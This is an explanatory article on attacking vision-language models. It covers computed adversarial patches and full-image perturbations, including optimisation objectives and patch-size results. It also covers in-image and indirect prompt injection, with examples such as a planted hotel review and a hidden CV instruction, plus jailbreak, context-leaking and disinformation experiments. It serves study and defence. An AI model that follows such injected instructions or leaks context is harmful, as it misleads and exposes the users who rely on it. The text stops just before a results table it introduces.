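# Adversarial patches and prompt injection against vision-language models

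## What does it mean to attack the output of a vision-language model?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, read scanned documents, answer questions about charts and operate software from screenshots. Attacking the model's output means preparing an input that makes it give an answer it would not otherwise give, against the interests of the person who relies on the answer or the company that runs the model.

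There are two main ways to attack the output of a vision-language model. The first is to compute a visual pattern that misleads the model. Such a pattern is called an adversarial patch if it covers only one region of an image or scene. The second is prompt injection, which some writers call prompt hijacking. The attacker places words where the model will read them, so that the model follows them as if they were instructions.

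### From pixels to an answer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a kitchen table and asks what colour the mug is. The model is LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. It takes the photograph at a size of 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 576 square regions, each 14 pixels wide. (The technical literature calls these squares patches too, but they have nothing to do with adversarial patches.)

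The vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into vectors, now produces a list of 1,024 numbers for each region. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book on these models, describes the usual procedure. The encoder converts each region into a vector separately, then runs the vectors through layers that update each one using information from the others. By the end, the vector for the mug's handle reflects the table around it as well. A change in one corner of the picture can therefore alter the vectors for regions far away.

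These vectors do not yet have the form that the language model works with. A small network called the connector converts each one into a vector of the right length, 4,096 numbers in this case. Meanwhile the model splits the user's question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole path as a single formula:

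answer = LM( FLAT( CONN( ψ(x) ), φ(σ) ) )

Here x is the image, ψ is the vision encoder, CONN is the connector, σ is the text, and φ maps each token to its vector. FLAT joins the image and text vectors into one sequence, and LM is the language model that processes it.

The language model produces its answer one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The probability of token tᵢ therefore depends on the picture, the question and all the answer tokens before it. If the output already describes the mug as blue, the next sentence will probably be about a blue mug. An attack that changes one early token can thus change much of what follows.

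Nearly every step from the pixels to these probabilities is smooth arithmetic, so anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can calculate how a small change to any pixel would raise or lower the probability of any word. The result is called the gradient, and computed visual attacks depend on it or on a substitute for it.

LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, but its three-part design is still in use. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision encoder, a connector and a language model in the same order. Qwen3-VL also takes image features from three depths of the encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model. Other designs differ more from LLaVA-1.5's. *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters* (2024) notes that Flamingo and CogVLM insert visual information directly into the language model instead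 of placing it alongside the text.

### How much of the picture gets through the connector

Connectors differ a good deal in how many vectors they pass on. The first three rows below show the models compared by Li, Tang and colleagues, and the fourth comes from *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023).

| Model | Image vectors before the connector | Image vectors after it |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 | 576 |
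| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 | 144 |
| Idefics2 | 576 | 64 |
| BLIP-2 | 257 | 32 |

LLaVA's connector converts the vectors one by one and drops none. Qwen2.5-VL's connector merges each block of four neighbouring regions into a single vector. BLIP-2's connector instead contains 32 learned query vectors, each of which gathers information from the whole picture. It outputs exactly 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, however large the image. This is less than a tenth of the numbers that went in. The designers meant this as a bottleneck, and training pushes the queries to keep whatever helps to produce the right text and discard the rest.

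This kind of compression hurts performance on some tasks. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) reports that 64 image vectors are enough for most tasks, but not for those that require a lot of reading. In *LLaVA-UHD v4*, Fang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained both types of connector under matched conditions, with equal numbers of output vectors. The type that merges neighbouring regions outperformed the query type in every setting, though the gap nearly closed under strong compression with the most training data.

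The number of vectors a connector passes on is a poor guide to what visual information survives, so a narrow connector may not keep attacks out, although BLIP-2 did resist in one experiment. Li, Tang and colleagues listed the pictures most similar to each picture in a collection, first using the vectors before the connector and then using those after it. For LLaVA, which keeps all 576 vectors, only about half of the list stayed the same. For Qwen2.5-VL, about nine tenths of it changed, but the vectors after the connector were better than the earlier ones at finding photographs of the same bird species. A connector therefore changes visual information as well as reducing it. An attacker who has the weights can also calculate through the connector just as through any other part of the model.

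### One context for pictures, data and instructions

After the connector, the picture is a series of vectors in the same sequence as the words. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's image vectors are "simply put in the context of the language model", like those of any other token. The context is all the input the language model uses to predict the next token. Besides the picture and the question, it may include the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), earlier turns of the conversation, and any web page or document the software has fetched.

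A model can often distinguish vectors that came from a picture from those that came from typed text. But this design has no rule that the model should follow instructions from one source and only describe or summarise material from another. Any such distinction has to come from what the model learned in training.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) examines this gap in text-only language models. In an ordinary model, a given token has the same vector whether it appears in the developer's instruction or in a document the model is supposed to summarise. The modified models apply a fixed rotation to the vector of every data token, so that instructions and data differ from the first layer on. Although these models had no training against attacks, the average success rate of injected instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text tasks and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.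 The unmodified models used for comparison already had special tokens to show where the data began and ended, so the gain came from more than marking those boundaries. The lack of a distinction between instruction and data vectors is evidently part of the reason injections work, but it can hardly be the only one, since more than a quarter of the injections in the harder set still succeeded.

Sources disagree about how far the flaw can be repaired. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, likens it to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database carries them out. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, thinks the comparison is dangerous. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to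 the database separately, because a database processes the two differently. A language model only predicts the next token, so it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely. Both accounts describe the same mechanism but disagree about what the analogy suggests for the remedy. The results in *ASIDE*, a real improvement that still left many attacks working, fit David C's caution better than hope for a complete fix.

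Images make the separation even harder. The model receives words inside an image as image vectors rather than text tokens, so a filter that checks only the typed text misses them. Developers deliberately train models to read these words. For Qwen3-VL, Qwen Team collected 30 million samples for training the model to read text in images, and synthesised roughly 30 million more to cover 29 additional languages. A model that couldn't read signs or invoices would be of little use to most customers, but the ability to read them also lets a model read text that an attacker has put in an image.

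### Patterns, budgets and access

An adversarial example is an input altered to change a model's output while still resembling an ordinary input. The idea is older than vision-language models. NIST dates gradient-based adversarial examples to 2013, when two research groups independently used them against systems that sort inputs into categories.

In a full-image perturbation, the attacker makes a small computed change to every pixel. Researchers limit the change with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the most that any pixel value may move. A typical colour image stores three values for each pixel, for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. With a budget of 16/255, each value may go up or down by at most 16, so a red value of 200 must stay between 184 and 216. This is about 6% of the scale in either direction, a modest change of shade. However, a picture of 336 by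 336 pixels has 338,688 such values, and the attacker can choose the change to each of them separately.

An adversarial patch leaves most of the picture unchanged. The attacker can usually use any colours within the patch, so a budget like 16/255 does not apply, and the constraints are the patch's size and position. People can generally see the patch, even if they take it for decoration or a sticker, but an attacker can print it and put it in front of a camera. NIST gives an early example from face recognition, in which researchers printed a pattern on spectacle frames. Unlike a change to a digital file, a printed pattern has to keep working at different distances and angles and in different light.

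What the attacker knows about the model matters as much as the pattern. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the answers. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also describes an intermediate case, in which attackers have the gradients of the vision encoder but not those of the rest of the model. This case is realistic because developers often build on a vision encoder that someone else has published. Of the 13 open models that the survey lists as common targets, nine use one of two encoder designs.

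Shared parts are one reason to expect transfer, where an attack built on one model also succeeds on another. An attacker without access to a company's model may compute the pattern on an open model and hope that it transfers. But according to the same survey, an attack on one vision-language model may not work on another, even when their architectures are similar.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction, and the attacker needs no gradients to write it. When the attacker puts the text in an image, the attack is called in-image text injection. Text in an image can also mislead the model without containing an instruction, as when someone sticks the word "pear" on an apple and the model reports a pear. A misleading label like this corrupts what the model recognises but doesn't take over its task.

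A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content it was trained to refuse. The term refers to this result, whether the attacker achieves it with typed text, words in a picture or a computed pattern. Many prompt injections are not jailbreaks, because they contain no request that the model would normally refuse.

### Who attacks whom

A user may attack the provider's safeguards. The user chooses both the picture and the question, and can try again after every failure. Because the user is not being deceived, the picture can look odd to a human without weakening the attack. Only the model itself or the provider's checks can resist the attack. Most jailbreaks are attacks of this kind, and NIST classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks.

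A third party may instead attack the user. The attacker doesn't tamper with the user's software, but controls something the model will process, such as an image on a web page, a document, or a poster on a wall. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection when the material contains instructions, and notes that the person harmed is often the model's own user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to recommend an interview, and the recruiter has no reason to doubt the model's answer.

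An attack is in some respects harder for a third party than for the user. Someone who puts up a poster does not know what the user will ask about it, which model will process the photograph or what angle it will be taken from. The attack may also have to go unnoticed by the user. So a demonstration in which the researcher chooses the picture, the question and the model may be good evidence that users can defeat safeguards, but rather weak evidence that third parties can deceive users.

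### Three kinds of bad output

Toxic output is abusive, hateful or threatening. For example, if a user asks for a description of a birthday cake, the model might generate a reply that only an idiot could have baked it. The problem is the language, and the description may otherwise be accurate.

Misleading output gives the reader a false belief that could affect a decision. For example, a user photographs a timetable that lists the last bus at nine, and the model outputs eleven. An answer can also mislead by omission, such as by giving the nine o'clock departure without the printed note that it does not run on Sundays.

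Hallucinated output describes something that the picture does not contain. For example, the model mentions a dog asleep on a bench when the photograph shows the bench empty. Hallucinated output can also be misleading, since a user who is afraid of dogs may well avoid the bench. A hallucination can be found by comparing the answer with the picture, but judging whether an answer is misleading also requires considering what a reader would conclude from it.

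Models make such mistakes without any attacker. Li, Tang and colleagues analysed a case in which a user asked LLaVA about the fifth number in a photograph and it wrongly answered "18". The researchers could not recover the vectors well after the connector for several of the regions that mattered for the answer. A false answer about a doctored picture therefore does not prove that the attack worked. Researchers also need to know the model's answer for the clean picture.

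### Two standards of success

Attackers may want to spoil an answer or to dictate one. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker decides beforehand what the answer should contain. Liu, Yang and colleagues express the difference through a loss L, a number that is small when the model's output is close to a given text and large when it is far from it. For an altered picture x′ and a question q:

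- untargeted: make L(M(x′, q), correct answer) as large as possible
- targeted: make L(M(x′, q), attacker's chosen answer) as small as possible

M(x′, q) is the model's output, and in both cases the alteration has to stay within the budget ε.

An attack can cause disruption, meaning that the answer differs from the one the model gives for the clean image, or delivery, meaning that the answer contains the content the attacker chose. Disruption is much easier to achieve. With free text it can be almost trivial, because "a cat on a sofa" and "a sofa with a cat on it" are different strings with the same meaning. Careful researchers therefore have to specify how large a difference counts as disruption.

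Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of trials that count as successful under the study's own criterion. If an attack on 100 pictures changes the meaning of 90 answers and gets the attacker's chosen sentence into 12 of them, its success rate is 90% by the first criterion and 12% by the second. The 90% may be the figure that matters to a third party who wants a driver's assistant to miss a road sign, while the 12% is the one that matters to a third party who wants a shopper to read a particular false claim about a product.

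## How does an adversarial patch change what the model says?

Adversarial patches are older than vision-language models. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues attacked image classifiers, networks that choose one label for a picture from a fixed list. They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and the classifier VGG16 labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a small printed sticker on the table, VGG16 labelled a new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in plain view.

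Most earlier attacks made small changes to every pixel of one particular picture. Brown and colleagues wanted a pattern that would work in any scene, so they computed it against many scenes at once:

p̂ = the patch p with the highest average of log P( toaster | A(p, x, ℓ, t) )

Here x is a background picture, ℓ is the patch's location in it, and t is a rotation and a change of size. A pastes the patch into the picture, and P is the probability that the classifier gives to "toaster". The average is over randomly chosen pictures, locations and transformations, so a pattern that works only on one tablecloth, or only in the top left corner, has a lower average than one that works almost everywhere.

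A patch that works in every scene has to be much larger than a change made for one picture. Brown and colleagues mention an earlier attack that changed one pixel in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, and still produced a wrong label for most of them. That attacker could compute a separate change for each picture and accept any wrong label, whereas the patch had to produce one chosen label in every scene.

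As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted a photograph of a real toaster into the same kinds of scenes, and it changed the label far less often than the computed patches did. They suggest that because a classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several objects, it learns to pick out the most conspicuous one. A computed pattern can be more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

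That explanation does not fully apply to a model that writes sentences. Brown and colleagues expected that a system that labels each object separately would report a toaster where the patch was, without changing its labels for the other objects. A vision-language model could similarly describe a banana lying next to a toaster. An attacker who wants to control the whole answer therefore needs an objective defined on the output text.

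### The objective for a model that writes

Suppose the attacker wants the model to give the answer y whatever the user asks. With the loss L from the previous section, which is small when the model's output is close to a given text, the objective becomes:

p̂ = the patch p with the lowest average, over all questions q in Q, of L( M( A(p, x, ℓ), q ), y )

M is the vision-language model, A again pastes the patch p into the picture x at location ℓ, and Q is a set of questions users might ask. The attacker may change only the pixels inside the patch, and the model's weights stay fixed.

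The loss breaks the chosen answer into its tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ:

L = − [ log P(y₁) + log P(y₂ | y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ]

Each probability also depends on the patched picture and the question. The bar means "given", so the second term uses the probability of the second token once the first is in place. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and negative when it is lower, so L falls towards zero as the chosen answer becomes certain. Gradients show whether to raise or lower each pixel value in the patch to reduce L.

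A whole sentence is a harder target than a label because the model has to get every token right. If the sentence has 12 tokens and the patch gives each one a probability of 90%, the model will produce the full sentence only about 28% of the time (0.9^12). At 99% per token, this rises to 89%. The later tokens are often easier, though, because a language model tends to finish a familiar phrase once it has produced the first half.

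### Why one image can work for questions the attacker never saw

In a model like LLaVA, the vision encoder processes the picture independently of the question, so a given patched picture always puts the same image vectors into the context. Only the surrounding text changes, and the attacker needs vectors that lead to the chosen answer despite those changes.

A pattern computed for one question can exploit peculiarities of its wording. The pixel changes that help the attack differ slightly from question to question. When the attacker averages over many questions, changes that help with only one tend to cancel out, while those that help with all of them add up. The resulting pattern has a fair chance of working on a new question, much as a model trained on many examples can handle a new one.

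In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect using full-image perturbations with a budget of 16/255, trying to make three models answer "unknown" to every question. An image computed for a single question seldom worked for others. Using five questions instead of one helped a lot, but using more than ten added little. Luo and colleagues improved the results further by also changing the questions' vectors during the computation, in the direction that made the attack harder. This meant the image was computed against a wider range of inputs than the written questions alone provided.

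An attack generalizes only across what the attacker averages over. When Luo and colleagues changed the picture as well as the question, success fell to nearly zero. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, instead averaged over pairs of pictures and questions, and their patterns did work on new pairs. Unusually, their attack is meant to let the model answer normally unless the question contains a trigger word. With a patterned frame six pixels wide around the picture, LLaVA-1.5 gave the exact target sentence on 89.5% of test pairs when the frame was computed from 40 pairs, and on 98.5% when it was computed from 160. More pairs did not always help. For patches in the four corners, doubling the number of pairs from 40 to 80 raised success from 3% to 50.5% in one setting but lowered it from 96% to 70% in another.

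### How large a patch has to be

*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) reports the most systematic early experiment with patches on a vision-language model. The researchers had full white-box access to the model they attacked, a version of LLaVA with a 13-billion-parameter language model. They optimized the images for average performance across 52,000 general instructions of the kind a user might give a chatbot, then tested them on 1,000 others.

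Their simplest goal was to make the model output a fixed sentence inviting the user to download a guide from a malicious website. A trial counted as a success only if the answer matched this sentence exactly, apart from spaces at either end. Such a strict test makes sense for a web address, since one wrong letter can leave the link useless.

A second goal was to leak the context by making the model write a command for an email tool to send the user's words to the attacker. The target text changes with every question because it has to include what the user typed. If the assistant is connected to a real email account, software might carry out the command.

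Bailey and colleagues tested square patches, some in a fixed position and others that could be placed anywhere in the image. The model's input is 224 by 224 pixels, so a patch with sides of 60 pixels covers about 7% of it (3,600 of 50,176 pixels). The table gives the percentages for the other sizes.

| Patch | Side (pixels) | Pixels covered | Share of image | Exact sentence | Leaked context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
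| Fixed | 40 | 1,600 | 3.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 60 | 3,600 | 7.2% | 95% | 4% |
| Fixed | 80 | 6,400 | 12.8% | 100% | 79% |
| Fixed | 100 | 10,000 | 19.9% | 100% | 92% |
| Movable | 120 | 14,400 | 28.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Movable | 160 | 25,600 | 51.0% | 98% | 0% |
| Movable | 200 | 40,000 | 79.7% | 99% | 36% |

For the fixed sentence, success rises from 0% to 95% as the patch grows from 40 to 60 pixels. Some of this jump may come from the strict criterion, which counts an answer with one wrong word as a failure. A 40-pixel patch could have disrupted many answers and still scored 0%.

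The smallest movable patch that worked covered more than half of the picture, seven times the area of the smallest fixed one. Even then it had little room to move, because a 160-pixel square can shift by at most 64 pixels in a 224-pixel image and always covers the central 96 by 96 pixels. The 7% result is therefore relevant mainly to an attacker who knows where the pattern will appear, for example in a fixed slot on a web page that an assistant views through screenshots. Someone who puts up a poster can't control where it will appear in the picture.

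Leaking the context was harder at every patch size where either attack worked. The model must reproduce a rigid format exactly and also copy text that the attacker has never seen, so a pattern that only forces one memorised string can't do it.

### Full-image results and a false claim about the Eiffel Tower

Bailey and colleagues ran the same two attacks with full-image perturbations and added two goals that they did not test with patches. One was a jailbreak, for which they collected harmful requests and computed an image that made the model begin its answer by agreeing to help. People then checked the answers to 100 new requests and counted a success only if the model made a reasonable attempt to fulfill the request.

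The other goal was disinformation: the model should answer as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. It would be hard to write out thousands of example answers consistent with this claim. Instead, Bailey and colleagues gave the model the claim in writing, together with an ordinary picture, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to each next token. They then computed an image that would produce the same probabilities without the written claim:

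x̂ = the image x with the lowest average, over q, of L( M(x, q), M(x₀, s + q) )

In this formula, x₀ is the ordinary picture, s is the written claim, and s + q is the claim followed by the question. Probabilities carry more information than finished answers. If someone asks for the capital of the United States, the written claim doesn't change the answer, but it slightly changes the probabilities of other words, and the computation can use those changes.

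| Limit on the change | Exact sentence | Leaked context | Jailbreak | Eiffel Tower in Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| 64/255 | not run | not run | not run | 70% |
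| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |

Changing each pixel by at most 4/255, less than 2% of the brightness scale, was enough to make the model output a chosen sentence. Making it answer as if the false claim about Rome were true took far larger changes. At a limit of 16/255, the model produced the exact sentence 99% of the time, but its answers were consistent with the false claim on only two of the 20 test questions. Giving the model the claim in writing worked on all 20.

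When the disinformation attack did work, the image also changed the model's answers to related questions. Asked which river runs beside the Eiffel Tower, the model named the Tiber. This makes the attack potentially more deceptive than one that produces a fixed sentence. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Phi*, point out that a fixed reply often has nothing to do with the user's question, so the user is likely to notice something is wrong.

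In the jailbreak column, success fell from 92% to 64% when there was no limit on the change to the image. The images were optimised to make the model produce the opening words of agreement, and some did this so well that the model agreed and then stopped. Those images lowered the loss, but the attack failed.

The results did not depend on one particular photograph. Bailey and colleagues repeated the context-leaking attack at 32/255 with five randomly chosen pictures, each with a different output format. The average success rate was 90%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

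### Comparison with computed text

Bailey and colleagues compared their images with text attacks computed by Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that uses gradients to search for a string of tokens to add to the end of every user's message. The strings, which are usually nonsense to a human, had success rates of 13.5% on the exact sentence, 0% on leaking the context and 82% on the jailbreak. Full-image perturbations with a budget of 8/255 or more did better on all three goals.

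The gap may be narrower than these figures suggest. In the fixed-sentence test, most of the text attack's answers contained the target sentence but counted as failures because the model added a few wrong tokens after it. The text attack would have done much better if the sentence had only needed to appear somewhere in the answer. It also used only 32 tokens, which Bailey and colleagues give as the number that LLaVA makes from an image. This figure looks too low, because LLaVA's connector keeps all the image vectors, and Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) count 576 of them for LLaVA in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*. The image attack therefore probably had many more positions to work with than the text attack.

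We also can't learn much about ordinary prompt injection from the comparison, because the strings were computed and placed in the user's own message. In ordinary prompt injection, a person writes a sentence in plain English and places it in a document or picture.

### Failure on other models

Bailey and colleagues measured all of these success rates on the model they had used to compute the images. When they gave BLIP-2 images meant to make LLaVA say the fixed sentence, the success rate was 0%. It was also 0% when they gave LLaVA the images made for BLIP-2.

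They then computed one image against LLaVA and InstructBLIP together by adding the two models' losses. The image produced the exact sentence 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% of the time on InstructBLIP. On BLIP-2, which was not used in the computation, it again produced the sentence 0% of the time. The loss on BLIP-2 fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4 during the computation, so the sentence became somewhat more probable there, but not probable enough for the model to produce it.

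Luo and colleagues successfully attacked BLIP-2 using its own gradients, so its narrow connector does not block such attacks. The transferred images failed because they were optimized for a different model.

This zero also comes from an early method that used at most two models in the computation. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a single full-image perturbation that, when added to many different pictures, steers the commercial models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 towards a chosen target. Bailey and colleagues thought that attacks of this type, which change what a picture appears to show, might transfer more easily than their own, which try to hide an instruction in the picture.

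### Words that nobody drew

Fixed patches looked like coloured noise, but several of the movable ones unexpectedly contained readable words from the target sentence, including "malware", "guide" and "download". Bailey and colleagues also saw a downward arrow, something like the Windows logo, and the face of a creature. Nobody had drawn these words and images, which emerged as the computation adjusted the patches solely to make the target sentence more probable.

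Bailey and colleagues suggest that this happens because a movable patch cannot rely on details tied to one position. This is plausible because LLaVA divides a picture into square regions. A fixed patch always falls on the same regions, so each pixel can be tuned to the region that contains it. If the patch moves by five pixels, the boundaries cut through it at different places, and finely tuned noise produces quite different vectors. A large printed word is much less sensitive to such a shift. Models have to recognise words anywhere in a picture, so words are among the few patterns that have a similar effect everywhere.

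Other findings fit this account. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly placed, rotated and scaled their computed patterns to push them towards sturdier structures such as letters and shapes. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that text laid over an object had the most influence on CLIP, the vision encoder in LLaVA, even when the text was irrelevant. If an encoder responds that strongly to words, a search for effective pixels is likely to produce words.

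Bailey and colleagues also tested their images against random noise and, separately, JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. The readable, movable patches still worked after heavy noise and strong compression. Full-image perturbations with larger budgets resisted noise better than those with smaller ones. The tests used only a small set of instructions, but none of the images had been designed to survive noise or compression.

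Patches fixed in one position can be much more fragile. When Sun and colleagues blacked out enough randomly chosen patch pixels in 300 pictures that had successfully attacked LLaVA-1.5, the success rate fell to around 5%. Their attack objectives differed from those of Bailey and colleagues, so position may not be the only reason for the contrast. Lu and colleagues' frames fell in between. Cropping and resizing hardly affected them, but noise reduced success from 89.5% to 74% on photographs and from 95.5% to 45.5% on computer-generated pictures.

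These words make it harder to separate adversarial patches from written text. An attacker usually computes a patch and writes an injection, but computation can evidently produce words too, and the model may then be reading them as text. Even so, a patch containing "download" does not quite fit the definition of in-image text injection, because the visible words are fragments of the answer the attacker wants, not an instruction to give that answer. They may work more like a misleading label, by making certain words more likely to appear in the output.

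It is uncertain how much of the effect comes from the readable words. In the toaster experiment, a recognisable photograph of the target did much worse than a computed pattern, which is a reason for caution about crediting the words. It would help to test the same words in plain type, at the same position and size, and the original patch with its words scrambled.

The image in the Eiffel Tower attack had the effect of a written claim without containing any writing. Bailey and colleagues had also tried the more direct method of making the image's vectors resemble those of the written claim, but like earlier researchers, they could not get them close enough to influence the model. An image can therefore have the effect of a sentence without its vectors closely resembling the sentence's.

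### Patches and full-image perturbations

On LLaVA, a full-image perturbation with a budget of 4/255 made the model output the exact target sentence 94% of the time, and a fixed patch covering 7% of the image did so 95% of the time.

Noise limited to a small budget is much harder for a person to see than a patch. A patch of coloured noise in a holiday photograph is obvious, but that may not matter, because Brown and colleagues observe that many systems process pictures without a person checking each one, and that people who do notice a patch may take it for art. They also disguised a patch as a tie-dyed peace sign, and it kept much of its effect. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), who found their patches through queries alone, even argue in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* that altering a few areas disturbs a picture less than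 spreading noise over all of it.

Patches are easier to reuse on new pictures than full-image perturbations. A full-image perturbation adds to or subtracts from the existing pixel values. If a pixel is already at 250 and the perturbation adds 16, the result is capped at 255 and part of the change is lost. Lan and colleagues give this as their reason for preferring patches and frames when one pattern must work on many pictures. A patch replaces the pixels it covers, so its own pixels are the same every time. However, it hides part of the picture, which a frame around the outside avoids.

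The patches used on LLaVA-1.5 were squares of 168 by 168 pixels in the upper left corner, covering a quarter of the model's 336 by 336 input. They were meant to make the model criticise whatever landscape, food or person was in the image. On landscapes not used to compute the patch, the average score for how well the answers matched this aim rose from 1.10 to 4.18 on a scale of 1 to 5.

Lu and colleagues compared the types directly on photographs, using 40 pairs to compute each attack. A full-image perturbation with a budget of 48/255 produced the exact target on 56.5% of the test pairs, compared with 87.5% for four corner patches with sides of 48 pixels and 89.5% for the six-pixel frame. Confining the change to a small area did not make the attack less successful here, given that the attacker could choose any colours within that area.

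An attacker can also combine the two types by changing only one region of the image, as with a patch, and keeping the change to each pixel small, as with a full-image perturbation. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) did this in *MIP against Agent* with pictures that appear in an assistant's screenshots.

Patches have a clearer advantage in physical attacks, because the attacker only has to print one and find a place to put it. Changing every pixel of a photograph by a precise small amount normally requires the digital file. The alternative is to interfere with the camera. Lu and colleagues suggest sticking a patterned film over the lens, though they describe this as mainly conceptual.

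Printing a patch still makes it less effective. When Brown and colleagues tried their sticker on a phone app they had not designed it for, it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the photograph. They recommend keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright. Bailey and colleagues pasted their patches into digital files and varied only the position. A poster on a wall would also have to work at different distances and angles and in different light, so it would probably have to fill even more of the picture than the 51% their movable patch needed to make that version of LLaVA produce an exact sentence.

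## How does injected text take over the model's answer?

Prompt injection exploits a model's training to follow instructions. David C dates the term to 2022 and describes the problem as a mistake by application developers, who combine their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt, then treat the model's answer as if the two had been kept separate.

### From untrusted words to an answer

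Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to summarise the guest reviews on a hotel's web page. The owner of a rival hotel has posted a review there that includes a request for AI models to recommend the rival. The software fetches the page and adds its text to the model's context, which puts the owner's request in the same sequence as the developer's instructions and the traveller's question.

The model's training data contained many requests followed by answers that carried them out, so a sentence phrased as a request makes a compliant answer more likely. The traveller's own request makes an ordinary summary more likely, and the model may follow either one. If it follows the injected request, the traveller reads fluent advice in the assistant's usual tone, with no sign that a competitor dictated it.

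In the notation used for patches, injected text i lowers the loss L( M(x, q + i), y ), where y is the answer the attacker wants. A patch lowers the loss by changing the picture x instead. The attacker has to search for pixels that do this, but can write an injection in ordinary language, which the model can already act on.

In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the written claim worked more reliably than any image computed to have the same effect. Ordinary language also makes it easy to ask for behaviour that no single target sentence could specify. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (*Not what you've signed up for*, 2023) observed that an attacker may only need to state a goal. The model can work out the details itself, for example by running more searches to find support for a false claim.

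### OWASP's broader definition

OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, released a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models in August 2026. Prompt injection is first on the list, as LLM01:2026. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, OWASP defines it as a vulnerability that occurs when input alters a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. The input may be typed text, a retrieved page, an image, a sound recording or something stored in the model's memory, and people need not be able to read or even see it.

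Under this definition, adversarial patches and misleading labels are both prompt injections. That breadth suits a developer who wants to list everything that could go wrong, but it makes the definition less useful for comparing computed patterns with written instructions.

OWASP distinguishes direct injection, where the user or someone with the user's access supplies the input, from indirect injection, where the input comes from an outside source that the user neither wrote nor saw. Like NIST, it classes jailbreaks as direct attacks. So if a user defeated a model's safety training with a computed image, OWASP would count that as direct prompt injection, even if the image contained no words.

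Prompt injection ranks first mostly because security practitioners voted for it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), it would not make the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that developers defend against it so heavily that few clean cases reach public databases. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare.

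### Text typed or pasted into the prompt

The most direct way to inject text is for the attacker to type it as the application's user. Greshake and colleagues credit Perez and colleagues with showing that typed prompts could replace an application's intended task or make it reveal its developer's instructions.

A user can also submit someone else's injection. Greshake and colleagues mention an exploit in which text copied from an attacker's website included a malicious prompt, so anyone who pasted the text into ChatGPT without checking it carried out the attack on themselves. This case fits awkwardly into OWASP's scheme because the user supplies the input but did not write it and may not have seen all of it.

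Attackers can also inject text through shared prompt templates. *GhostPrompt* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user copies a template from an online platform and applies it to their own pictures. The attacker has added a suffix to the template, a string of tokens computed to make the model give a chosen reply whatever the picture shows. In the published example, the suffix is a series of disconnected words, so it is more like an adversarial patch made of text than a written instruction.

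Earlier methods usually kept one picture fixed while computing the suffix, and the result often failed on other pictures. Zeng and colleagues instead used this objective:

δ̂ = the suffix δ with the lowest average, over pictures x, of the highest L( M(x + v, q + δ), y ) that any allowed change v can cause

Here q is the template and y is the chosen reply. The computation alternates between changing a picture so that the current suffix works as badly as possible and adjusting the suffix to work on that picture. Luo and colleagues did the reverse, altering the questions' vectors to work against their attack image. Making the pictures difficult mattered more than using many of them. A suffix computed from 1,000 pictures without altering them levelled off at a lower success rate than the full method reached with about 20.

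The attack used white-box access to four open models. The table shows success rates for three of the target replies on photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection. The last column shows the best result among the eight comparison methods for the longest of these replies.

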